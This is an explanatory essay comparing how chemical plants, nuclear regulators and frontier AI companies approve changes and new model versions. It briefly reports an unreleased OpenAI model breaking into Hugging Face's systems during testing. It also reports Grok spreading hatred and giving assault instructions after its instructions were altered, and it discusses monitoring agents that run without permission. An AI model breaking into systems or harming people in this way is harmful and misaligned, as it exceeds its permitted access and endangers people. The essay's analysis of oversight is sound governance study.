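The current management-of-change section of eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect the process. It exempts only a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification. For example, a plant can replace a worn valve with one of the same size, material and pressure rating without going through the management-of-change procedure.

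Before making any other change, the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last, and the authorisation it requires. The employer decides who gives that authorisation. The rule does not require the approver to be an engineer or to be independent of the people who want the change.

Before the process starts up again, the employer must inform and train the employees who operate it, and any maintenance and contract workers whose tasks will change. Boeing had no such duty to airline pilots when it expanded MCAS. If a modification is significant enough to alter the plant's written safety information, the employer must also carry out a pre-startup safety review to confirm that training is complete and adequate procedures are in place.

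The rule is more specific about expertise when a plant analyses the hazards of a whole process. The team must have expertise in engineering and process operations, and it must include at least one employee with experience of that process and someone who knows the method of analysis. However, the employer has to reconvene such a team only every five years, and the rule does not require it to examine each change in between. If a plant retrained a model every month, 60 versions could go into service between team reviews.

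### A new control system at a pesticide plant

On 28 August 2008, an explosion at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers. The production unit was restarting after a long shutdown, during which the company had installed a new computer control system and a new pressure vessel. The control system was conventional software, not AI. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its report in 2011.

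The vessel was meant to break down leftover methomyl, a toxic insecticide, in hot solvent. Operators were supposed to fill it with clean solvent and heat it before adding any methomyl. Automatic safety devices were there to stop them from adding it too early, but staff bypassed those devices during the restart. Methomyl built up in the vessel and reacted out of control.

The board found that the pre-startup safety review had been inadequate, that operators had too little training on the new control system, and that nobody had evaluated several temporary changes. It also found that the control room had too little technical expertise during the restart. Bypassing a safety device is a change to the process, but people under pressure to restart a unit may not think of it as one. A review that checked only whether the new software worked would have missed most of these problems.

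### A retrained model for pump settings

In an invented example, a chemical plant uses water to cool a reactor, because the reaction gives off heat and becomes dangerous above 90°C. A model uses the reactor's temperature, the rate at which chemicals enter and the temperature of the cooling water to recommend a pump speed, which the operator can accept or change. The company retrains the model on the past year's data to reduce the plant's electricity bill.

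| Matter to address before the change | What it means for the pump model |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why the company wants the new version, and whether its training data include hot days, clogged pipes and emergencies |
| Effect on safety and health | When the new version recommends less cooling than the old one, and how close the reactor then comes to 90°C |
| Operating procedures | When operators should override the recommendation, and how they run the pump if the model fails |
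| Time period | Whether this is a trial, and when permission for it ends |
| Authorisation | Who can approve or refuse the new version |

The supplier may argue that the company can skip all of this because the new model is a replacement in kind. Suppose both versions satisfy the design specification, which requires the model to recommend a speed between 40 and 100 per cent and predict the reactor's temperature to within two degrees on average.

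On a hot day with a partly clogged cooler, however, the old version recommends 85 per cent and the new one 60 per cent. The reactor settles at 82°C at the higher speed and 88°C at the lower speed. If a feed valve then sticks and the reactor warms by one degree a minute, the operator has two minutes to act instead of eight. If the plant's hazard analysis assumed an operator needs five minutes, the update has made that analysis wrong, even though both recommendations are within the permitted range.

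Two models with the same average accuracy may behave differently, whereas two valves with the same specification behave almost identically. The plant could tighten the model's specification by listing difficult situations and requiring the recommended speed to keep the reactor at least five degrees below its limit in each one. The new version would fail this requirement on the hot day. Process engineers and operators would have to write the list, and they could still leave out the situation that later causes an accident. A specification that required the new version to make the same recommendation as the old one in every situation would rule out any useful retraining.

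It is safer to read the rule as treating all retraining as a change. The exemption would still cover reinstalling the same model on an identical computer. The rule lets the employer design its own procedure, so treating retraining as a change need not mean a committee meeting every month. A plant could use a shorter review for a version that never recommends less cooling than the old one, provided someone checks whether more cooling could cause a different problem.

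### When a nuclear plant needs permission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Each plant has a safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and analyses possible accidents. Under 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*), the operator may depart from that description without a licence amendment if the change does not require new technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence, and does not meet any of the rule's eight criteria.

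| The plant needs prior permission if the change would... | Type of test |
|---|---|
| make an accident already analysed more than minimally more frequent | Degree |
| make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely | Degree |
| make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse | Degree |
| make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse | Degree |
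| make possible a type of accident that nobody has analysed | Novelty |
| make possible a malfunction with a result that nobody has analysed | Novelty |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | Fixed limit |
| depart from the approved method of calculating that the plant is safe | Method |

The rule, like the European Union's test for a substantial modification, compares a change with what an earlier assessment covered. A change that meets any one criterion needs permission, even if it makes the plant safer in other ways.

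Most plants follow a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body (NRC, 2001). Under the guide, staff first screen a change by asking whether it affects a design function (something the safety report relies on the plant to do), the way people or equipment perform or control that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. If it affects none of these, they can go ahead without applying the eight criteria. The reason given in comments on the guide in 2000 was that such changes could not meet any of the criteria, so a full evaluation would waste resources.

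If the answer to any of the three questions is yes, the plant does a full evaluation. Staff work through the eight criteria and write down why the change does or does not need permission. The plant must keep that written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC may therefore first read about a self-approved change long after the plant has made it. A change that the plant wrongly screens out may not appear in the summary.

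### The pump model at a nuclear plant

Suppose a similar model recommends speeds for a nuclear plant's feedwater pumps, which supply water to the steam generators. Whether an update needs full evaluation depends partly on what else the company changes along with the model.

An industry draft by NEI (2016) describes a closely comparable case, in which a plant replaces manual control of feedwater with an automatic system. The system uses both the water level and the pressure in the steam generators, whereas operators had used only the level. NEI judged that the move to automatic control and the addition of pressure fundamentally altered how the plant performed the function. It did not consider the use of digital equipment a fundamental change in itself.

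| Update to the feedwater model | Likely result under NEI's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Larger type on the operator's screen | Screened out |
| Retraining with the same inputs; operators still set the pumps | Open to dispute |
| Steam pressure added as an input | Full evaluation |
| The model sets the pumps itself | Full evaluation |

The second row is the difficult case. The rule includes assumed operator actions and response times among the procedures that the safety report describes. If operators usually accept the model's advice, a version that leaves them less time to respond affects an assumption in the report. An engineer could still argue that retraining changes nothing in the report because the operator controls the pump, but the plant would be wise to do the full evaluation.

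NRC staff disputed the industry's view of digital equipment. They argued that a digital system should in some respects count as worse than the analogue one it replaces, because the NRC assumes that digital systems can suffer a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several pieces of equipment at once. Suppose two pumps each receive a dangerously wrong setting once in 1,000 occasions. If the errors are independent, both pumps will be wrong together once in a million occasions. If one AI model advises on both pumps and makes the same mistake for each, both could be wrong together once in 1,000 occasions.

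Such a failure would also raise the question of whether it is new, since an old safety report is unlikely to cover a model that gives plausible but wrong advice for every pump. The NRC does not allow a plant to claim that a malfunction has no different result merely because no earlier safety analysis exists for comparison.

These judgements have caused problems even with conventional software. In 2002 the NRC endorsed an industry report on digital upgrades. After plants began using it, NRC inspectors found inconsistencies in how the plants carried out and documented their evaluations. The NRC has since endorsed, with additions, a 2020 supplement on digital changes, according to its *RG 1.187, Rev. 2*.

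### How much is more than minimal?

The NRC has never defined "minimal" precisely for all purposes. While it was revising the rule, its commissioners directed that the word should mean more than negligible, according to an NRC (1999) staff paper. Another NRC paper from that year reports that when commenters wanted a clearer definition, the trade body said it could not define the word more definitively than its existing guide did.

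In July 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed an optional numerical test for the first two criteria. A plant could use its probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to a serious accident, or keep using engineering judgement. The other six criteria would still apply.

The proposed limits are in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC. A change would have to add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ core damage accidents per reactor-year, or one in two million reactor-years. The limit for an early release of a large amount of radioactive material would be ten times lower. The plant's total risk would also have to stay below a ceiling, which for core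 damage is one accident in 10,000 reactor-years.

Invented figures show what the first limit would mean for the feedwater model. Suppose that one loss of feedwater in 100,000 leads to core damage. The largest increase in feedwater losses that the update could cause is then:

(5 × 10⁻⁷) ÷ (1 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.05 a year, or one extra loss every 20 years

To show this with 95 per cent confidence from operating experience alone, the plant would need about 60 reactor-years without a loss caused by the model. A company that retrains the model every year would never collect that much evidence on one version. It could simulate thousands of difficult situations instead, but the result would depend on how realistic the situations were and how the simulated operators responded to bad advice.

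As a safeguard, the proposal would let a plant use the numerical test only if its risk assessment fully covered the proposed change and the NRC had already accepted that assessment for another application. Many risk assessments probably do not represent operators who follow a learned model. A plant would have to add such operators before its calculation was meaningful, and it would need evidence for the new failure probabilities.

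Plants would also have to show that they had kept adequate safety margins and defence in depth (several independent layers of protection). ACRS warned that the draft guidance has little detail on how to judge either. NRC staff currently check these judgements when a plant submits a risk-based application, but under the proposal the plant would approve its own. ACRS therefore recommended that early audits focus on these judgements.

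Another part of the proposal resembles the FDA's change control plans for medical devices. At present, a plant generally needs permission to switch to a new method of safety analysis, even a more accurate one, unless the NRC has already approved that method for the purpose. Under the proposal, the NRC could approve a programme for validating the plant's analytical models, and the plant could then change its methods within that programme. This could help a company that uses machine learning to calculate whether a reactor is safe, but it would not pre-approve new versions of a model that recommends pump settings to operators.

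Comments on the proposal were due by 31 August, according to *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026). The proposal was apparently still unfinished on 28 October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same presidential order.

The NRC's work on AI has been more general. Its 2023 strategic plan describes four levels of AI use, from helping people understand data to full autonomy. The feedwater model would fit the second level, where software makes recommendations that could affect safety and a person vets and carries them out. In September 2024, the NRC also published a paper with the Canadian and British nuclear regulators on developing AI for nuclear uses. Neither document replaces the eight criteria, so a plant still has to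 apply them to each new version.

### The December 2025 guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more direct advice on AI in industrial plants. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other cybersecurity and security agencies, representing seven countries in all. It covers computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary and does not override existing law.

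The agencies call it "critical" to involve experts in operational technology, information technology and AI. For the pump model, an operations engineer would know that a clogged cooler needs more water, an IT specialist would know what happens if the network delays a sensor reading, and an AI specialist would know whether the training data included either problem. The agencies also want senior leaders, cybersecurity teams and, where necessary, suppliers to take part.

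They are wary of giving AI direct control because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend limiting such control unless a person is involved, and write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. For more passive systems, they suggest that operators and engineers put the AI's recommendations through an existing change management process.

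That works for a model that recommends replacing a pump next month, because someone has time to assess the proposal, but not for one that recommends a new pump speed every five minutes, or 288 times a day. For the second model, the plant could sensibly approve a range of speeds and each new version of the model, and leave individual recommendations to the operator. The guidance does not distinguish between approving a recommendation and approving an update to the model that produces it.

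CISA and its partners encourage plants to keep refining models with new data, test them in simulation or on separate equipment before using them in production, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional or manual control. They also advise buyers to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to explain their AI features and let operators control when those features can be disabled. A plant could use the same contract to require notice of every new model version.

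But the agencies do not specify who should sign off on an update, or whether the three kinds of expert should decide or only advise. If the AI specialist is satisfied with the pump model's test results and the operations engineer is not, the guidance offers no way to settle the disagreement. It does not require an independent reviewer or define which updates are significant enough for a new review. The agencies ask for clear roles and accountability but leave each company to assign them. At a chemical plant covered by OSHA's rule, the employer must at least address authorisation before the retrained model goes into use.

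## Frontier AI companies, where executives decide on release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each company, like a chemical plant, has a written procedure for authorising a new version. The companies wrote these procedures themselves, and they don't need an American regulator's approval to release a model. The procedures mainly cover catastrophes, such as a model helping an amateur make a biological weapon or people losing control of an AI system. At all three companies, managers decide whether to release a model, and specialists in biology or cybersecurity test it and advise them.

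### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI sets out its rules in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Staff test each new model for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research that could speed up the model's own improvement. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders from different departments. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in an area, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat, the group also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards.

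At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release. Management appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without them, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. The board of directors can reverse management's decision and stop a release, but it does not have to approve releases in advance.

An update needs this review if it might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report covers. OpenAI gives four examples:

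- any frontier model that it plans to release outside the company;
- an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, if it substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only employees use it;
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it, if the change makes the old reports inapplicable;
- an incremental update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

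The last example is hard to apply in practice, because OpenAI can discover an unexpected gain only by testing an update that nobody expected to need a test. Retrained or compressed versions of a model below the High threshold normally need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a large gain. As in a hospital or a nuclear plant, whether a change gets closer review depends heavily on the person who first classifies it.

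Biologists and security specialists take part at several points. Domain experts wrote the questions that test whether a model can help with the laboratory steps of making a biological weapon. If the automated results are unclear, the Safety Advisory Group can request a deeper study, in which experts may try to misuse the model or run laboratory trials. It may also ask independent specialists for an opinion as part of the evidence. The draft Annex 22 would have the process expert in a European drug factory define the pass mark, which would give that expert more formal authority than a biologist at OpenAI has.

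OpenAI's framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's other safety tests have to catch updates that endanger individual users, as the flattering version of ChatGPT did in April 2025.

OpenAI lists a conventional change management process for its systems, applications and infrastructure among its security controls for High-capability models. Changes to critical infrastructure should have more than one approver. Releasing a model formally requires only one, although many people will have examined the model by then.

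### Danger before release

During a test in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A review held just before public release would have come too late to prevent the breach.

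OpenAI also had early evidence that another model, Astra, might be extremely capable at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* presents both developments as signs of growing risk. The company paused work on Astra and announced on 18 August that it would rewrite the framework. It also made continuous monitoring compulsory when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning. This monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing.

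On 1 September, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The episode is evidence that the framework can slow the company down, at least when the danger is one of the three the framework tracks.

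### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic relies on an assessment of each new model and on periodic risk reports about all its models. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it publishes these reports, which set out the dangers and its reasons for continuing to develop and release models. Version 2 of the policy, from 2024, gave the final decision to the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer.

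According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3, from February 2026, requires more than management's approval if Anthropic argues that going ahead is acceptable partly because other companies' models already pose a similar danger. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report as well. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the trust elects some of the company's directors. The extra approval is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting.

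OpenAI has a similar clause but requires no extra approver. It may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about OpenAI's 2025 framework when it appeared, and that several praised the company for publishing it voluntarily.

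Anthropic's rules for outside review have changed quickly. Version 3.0 required a review only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request a review itself, and it approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) promised more transparency and accountability when it announced version 3, but that version dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

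Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, calls for a risk assessment before the first outside release of a frontier model. Staff repeat the assessment for a later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. If a model reaches a critical capability level, they write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release.

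| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Safety staff, with outside testers for some models | Staff, with outside reviewers for some reports | Safety staff, with outside testers for some models |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal specialists and any outside reviewers | Internal safety specialists |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Management; also the board and trust if the case rests on rivals' models | Internal governance body |
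| What triggers a fresh assessment | A plausible chance of crossing a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover | A regular reporting cycle, and each new frontier model | A first release, or a version with materially greater capability |
| Who outside management can stop a release | The board, by reversing the decision | The board; the trust, by withholding approval in the case above | The framework names nobody |

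METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared three early company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three companies intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Boards have since gained some formal powers over releases, while third parties have mainly gained access to information.

### What the European code requires

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Before releasing a model that could pose large-scale risks, a signatory must assess those risks and explain in a report to the EU's AI Office why they are acceptable.

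The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. For instance, further training may have changed what the model can do, the company may have connected the model to new tools, or a serious incident may have occurred. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before it makes the change available.

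For its most capable models, a signatory must also send an updated report at least every six months. It does not have to if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is about as safe as a suitable reference model, or safer.

The code also requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators test its model. The company can skip this if the model is similarly safe to the reference model or safer, or if the company has searched properly and found no suitable evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

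In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI accepts the duty to update its reports and says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. The framework is less definite than the code about outside expertise, stating that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". Its threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, which is lower than the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. It also covers harmful manipulation, but OpenAI has only begun to develop a way to assess this risk and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A psychologist who objected to a more manipulative update would therefore have no fixed threshold to cite.

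The AI Office receives the report but does not approve the release. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This allows an outside body to stop a release, though generally after the model has reached the market.

### Grok, where the model had not changed

Most of these procedures assess a model's capabilities. Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show that an update can change how a chatbot behaves without making it more capable. The company's chatbot, Grok, answers users' posts on the social network X.

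On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had altered Grok's standing instructions at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The person, whom xAI did not name, had circumvented the company's review process for such changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions so that the public could comment on changes, to prevent employees from altering them without review, and to have staff monitor the answers around the clock.

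Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. It also told users how to break into a named man's home and assault him. xAI traced the behaviour to a change in the code that prepares posts for the model, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. The change restored obsolete instructions, including one to match the tone and language of the post Grok was answering and another to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct. The first of these led Grok to imitate the hatred in hateful threads.

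The faulty code ran for about 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies. The company deleted the old instructions, tested the whole system on simulated versions of the threads that had caused trouble, and added further checks before release.

The May reforms targeted people who evade review and did little against the July fault. Publishing the main instructions does not reveal text that other code adds later. Outsiders cannot fully confirm xAI's explanation, because around the same time the company had also added a line to the published instructions telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the line on 8 July. That line and the text added by the other code may both have contributed to Grok's behaviour.

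A useful review would have tested the complete service, including the instructions, the surrounding code and real threads from X, because a test of Grok's knowledge of biology or hacking would have given the same result before and after both changes. Someone who moderates extremist content could have supplied the worst threads and would probably have seen at once how the instruction to "match the tone" would affect Grok's replies to them.

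### The argument from critical systems

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have spent decades on the safety of critical software, argue that AI companies often examine too little of the system. In Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they describe how engineers approve something like an autopilot, in eight steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the people involved.
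2. State what the system must achieve in that environment.
3. Look for circumstances that could lead to harm.
4. Write safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that those requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the finished system meets the requirements.
8. Assemble the evidence in a safety case, which others can challenge before anyone authorises the system's use.

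Bloomfield and Rushby write that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in step 7. The accidents came from mistakes in step 5 or earlier. They cite the two 737 MAX crashes as a typical, if egregious, example. The requirements did not deal properly with a single faulty sensor, so more testing against them would not have helped.

AI makes both halves of the process harder. Engineers do not understand in detail how a learned model produces its answers, which weakens steps 6 and 7. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot properly complete steps 1 to 5 because it does not know where people will use the model. A hospital that builds a triage assistant on such a model has to complete those steps itself, and may have to repeat them when the supplier changes the model.

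The company frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined relied on weak evidence, such as experts trying to provoke bad answers, and on adjusting the model when the experts succeeded. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse. They would put more trust in a separate, simpler component that checks the model's actions and that engineers can verify thoroughly. They would also count the distribution of updates as part of the system, citing CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update disabled millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

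Part of this criticism is out of date. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes monitors, restricted permissions and human approval of an agent's actions, all of which are outside the model. But the Hugging Face break-in happened because OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring for that model. The more basic objection still applies, because a list of dangerous capabilities cannot replace an analysis of how a particular service could hurt someone.

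### Safety cases that change with the model

English hospitals already keep safety cases for their software, and several researchers want AI developers to do the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. A traditional safety case stays largely valid until the next design change, but an AI system can change much more often, and its developers may discover new abilities only after training. The owner of an application may not control when it changes if another company maintains the underlying model.

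Lee and colleagues propose revising the safety case with each version. Software would import new test results and trace which claims depend on them. A government body or accredited third party would check the revised case, and a registry would keep the approved versions so that auditors could compare them.

To see what a revision would involve, suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives novices no meaningful help in making a biological weapon, and supports that claim in four ways.

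| Part of the argument | Evidence | After retraining | After adding web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks practical laboratory knowledge | Tests written by biologists | Repeat | Repeat with search switched on |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Experts try to get round the refusals | Repeat | Repeat |
| A separate filter blocks dangerous answers | Tests on a stored set of such answers | Repeat on the new model's answers | Check that the filter also sees the search results |
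| Only vetted researchers can use the unfiltered version | Access records | Still valid | Still valid |

The third row is easy to get wrong. Suppose the old model gives a dangerous answer to one dangerous request in 100, and the filter misses one such answer in 100. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous answer reaches the user once in 10,000 requests. The retrained model fails just as often but phrases its answers differently, so the filter now misses half of them. A dangerous answer then gets through once in 200 requests:

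(1 ÷ 100) × (1 ÷ 2) = 1 ÷ 200

The danger has risen fiftyfold, although the refusal rate and the filter have not changed. Software could flag that the filter test is old, but a person has to recognise that it no longer supports the claim.

Safety evidence can also fail between updates. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not noticed a gap in one of its classifiers, the automatic filters that detect dangerous requests. It revised an earlier risk rating as a result, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A safety case reviewed only when the model changed could have relied on that filter for all eleven months.

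Lee and colleagues illustrate their approach with a government system that evaluates tenders, which is very different from a frontier model or an AI system used on a hospital ward. No study yet shows that living safety cases prevent accidents. They could also become a formality if software updated the figures every week and nobody reread the argument.

OpenAI has endorsed the idea in principle and would apply it before release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

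### What METR found in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long. The blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of such reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company could have withheld. METR then checked parts of the report with more access than the public had.

One section concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Faster progress leaves less time to review each new version, so the threshold acts as an early warning for the whole approval process. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in its research but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version.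 Its central estimate there was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed "plausible".

METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, a year's progress at the old pace takes about six months and three days, compared with six months at exactly double. Nobody can measure research progress that finely, so METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

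METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR had been more critical of the previous report, from February. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

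Five days after the November review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before the filing, Anthropic had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the assessment covers a single model, while the filing covers the company's research as a whole. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have influenced the filing, but Anthropic did not give METR's review as the reason.

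The public could see little of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since a faster race would leave less time for safety work. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

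These terms were better than those for a lighter review the month before, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review's publication, but it made no redactions. METR's November review appeared 16 weeks after the mid-July date of the models it assessed, so it could correct the record and influence later decisions but could not have stopped those models.

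The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a one-month pilot in which METR examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR assessed the risk of agents running without the company's permission, which a review of public releases could miss.

### A resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

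The August pause supports OpenAI's reply. Robinson's criticism also deserves weight, because outsiders learn about OpenAI's releases largely from reports that Robinson's team wrote. But Robinson criticizes the company's culture in general without identifying a release it should have stopped, and one departure does not show what most of its reviewers think.

In November OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work as embedded assessors. They will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment, which means whether the models pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on secure on-site access, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. An assessor who can question employees is more likely to hear an objection like Robinson's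 before executives decide.

### The case for speed and inside knowledge

The companies have a serious argument for keeping the decision in-house, because outside review could delay improvements. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could develop and release better models more often than ever, and that its tests had to keep pace. Its approach is to run automated tests on every model within the framework's scope and to use slower expert studies to check that those tests still work. If the company finished a new version every month and each outside review took 16 weeks, about four versions would be waiting at any time. By the time reviewers approved one, its developers would be working on later versions, and users would have gone without any improvements it contained, including safety improvements.

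Companies need to be able to withdraw a harmful version quickly. When Grok was spreading threats and hatred, waiting for an outside panel to approve the shutdown would have been absurd. But that urgency does not justify releasing a new version just as quickly. A company could let any senior engineer on duty withdraw a version while requiring several people to approve a new one.

Employees also know things that outsiders do not, such as the failed experiments, the training data and the incidents that never became public. Some of that information would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's private report shows that its staff had already recognised most of the uncertainty that METR later described. But the public version sounded more certain, which shows the risk of relying on insiders alone. OpenAI's employees also misjudged the model that broke into Hugging Face, despite their inside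 knowledge.

Competition is a harder problem, because a company that waits for a thorough review may fall behind while its rivals keep releasing models, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's policy therefore includes recommendations for the whole industry, separate from the company's own commitments. A common rule would remove much of the disadvantage of waiting, but only for the companies and countries it covered.

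## Software surveys that question the value of approval boards

The strongest evidence against heavy approval comes from conventional software, not AI. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group now part of Google Cloud, surveys people who build and run software, mostly for businesses. DORA found that teams released changes more slowly if they needed permission from a manager or board outside the team, and found no sign that fewer of their changes failed. If the same were true of safety-critical AI, outside approval would delay improvements without protecting anyone.

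The usual outside body is a change advisory board, a group of managers and technical staff who approve changes to a company's computer systems.

### The samples and the measures

The finding dates from Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), which had more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries. In DevOps, developers and operations staff work closely together and release software often. Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018), in *Accelerate*, drew on that survey and the next three, which together had over 23,000 responses from more than 2,000 organisations. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) examined the question again with almost 1,000 new respondents.

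By 2019 the researchers were measuring a team's performance in four ways: how often it releases, how long finished code takes to reach users, how quickly it restores service after a failure, and what share of its changes fail. A change fails if it degrades the service and needs a fix or a rollback. Respondents estimated all four measures themselves.

| Source | Effect of outside approval on speed | On recovery time | On failed changes |
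|---|---|---|---|
| Puppet Labs, 2014 | Much slower | None | Negligible reduction |
| *Accelerate*, 2018 | Slower | Slower | No correlation |
| DORA, 2019 | Worse overall performance | Not reported separately | No evidence of a reduction |

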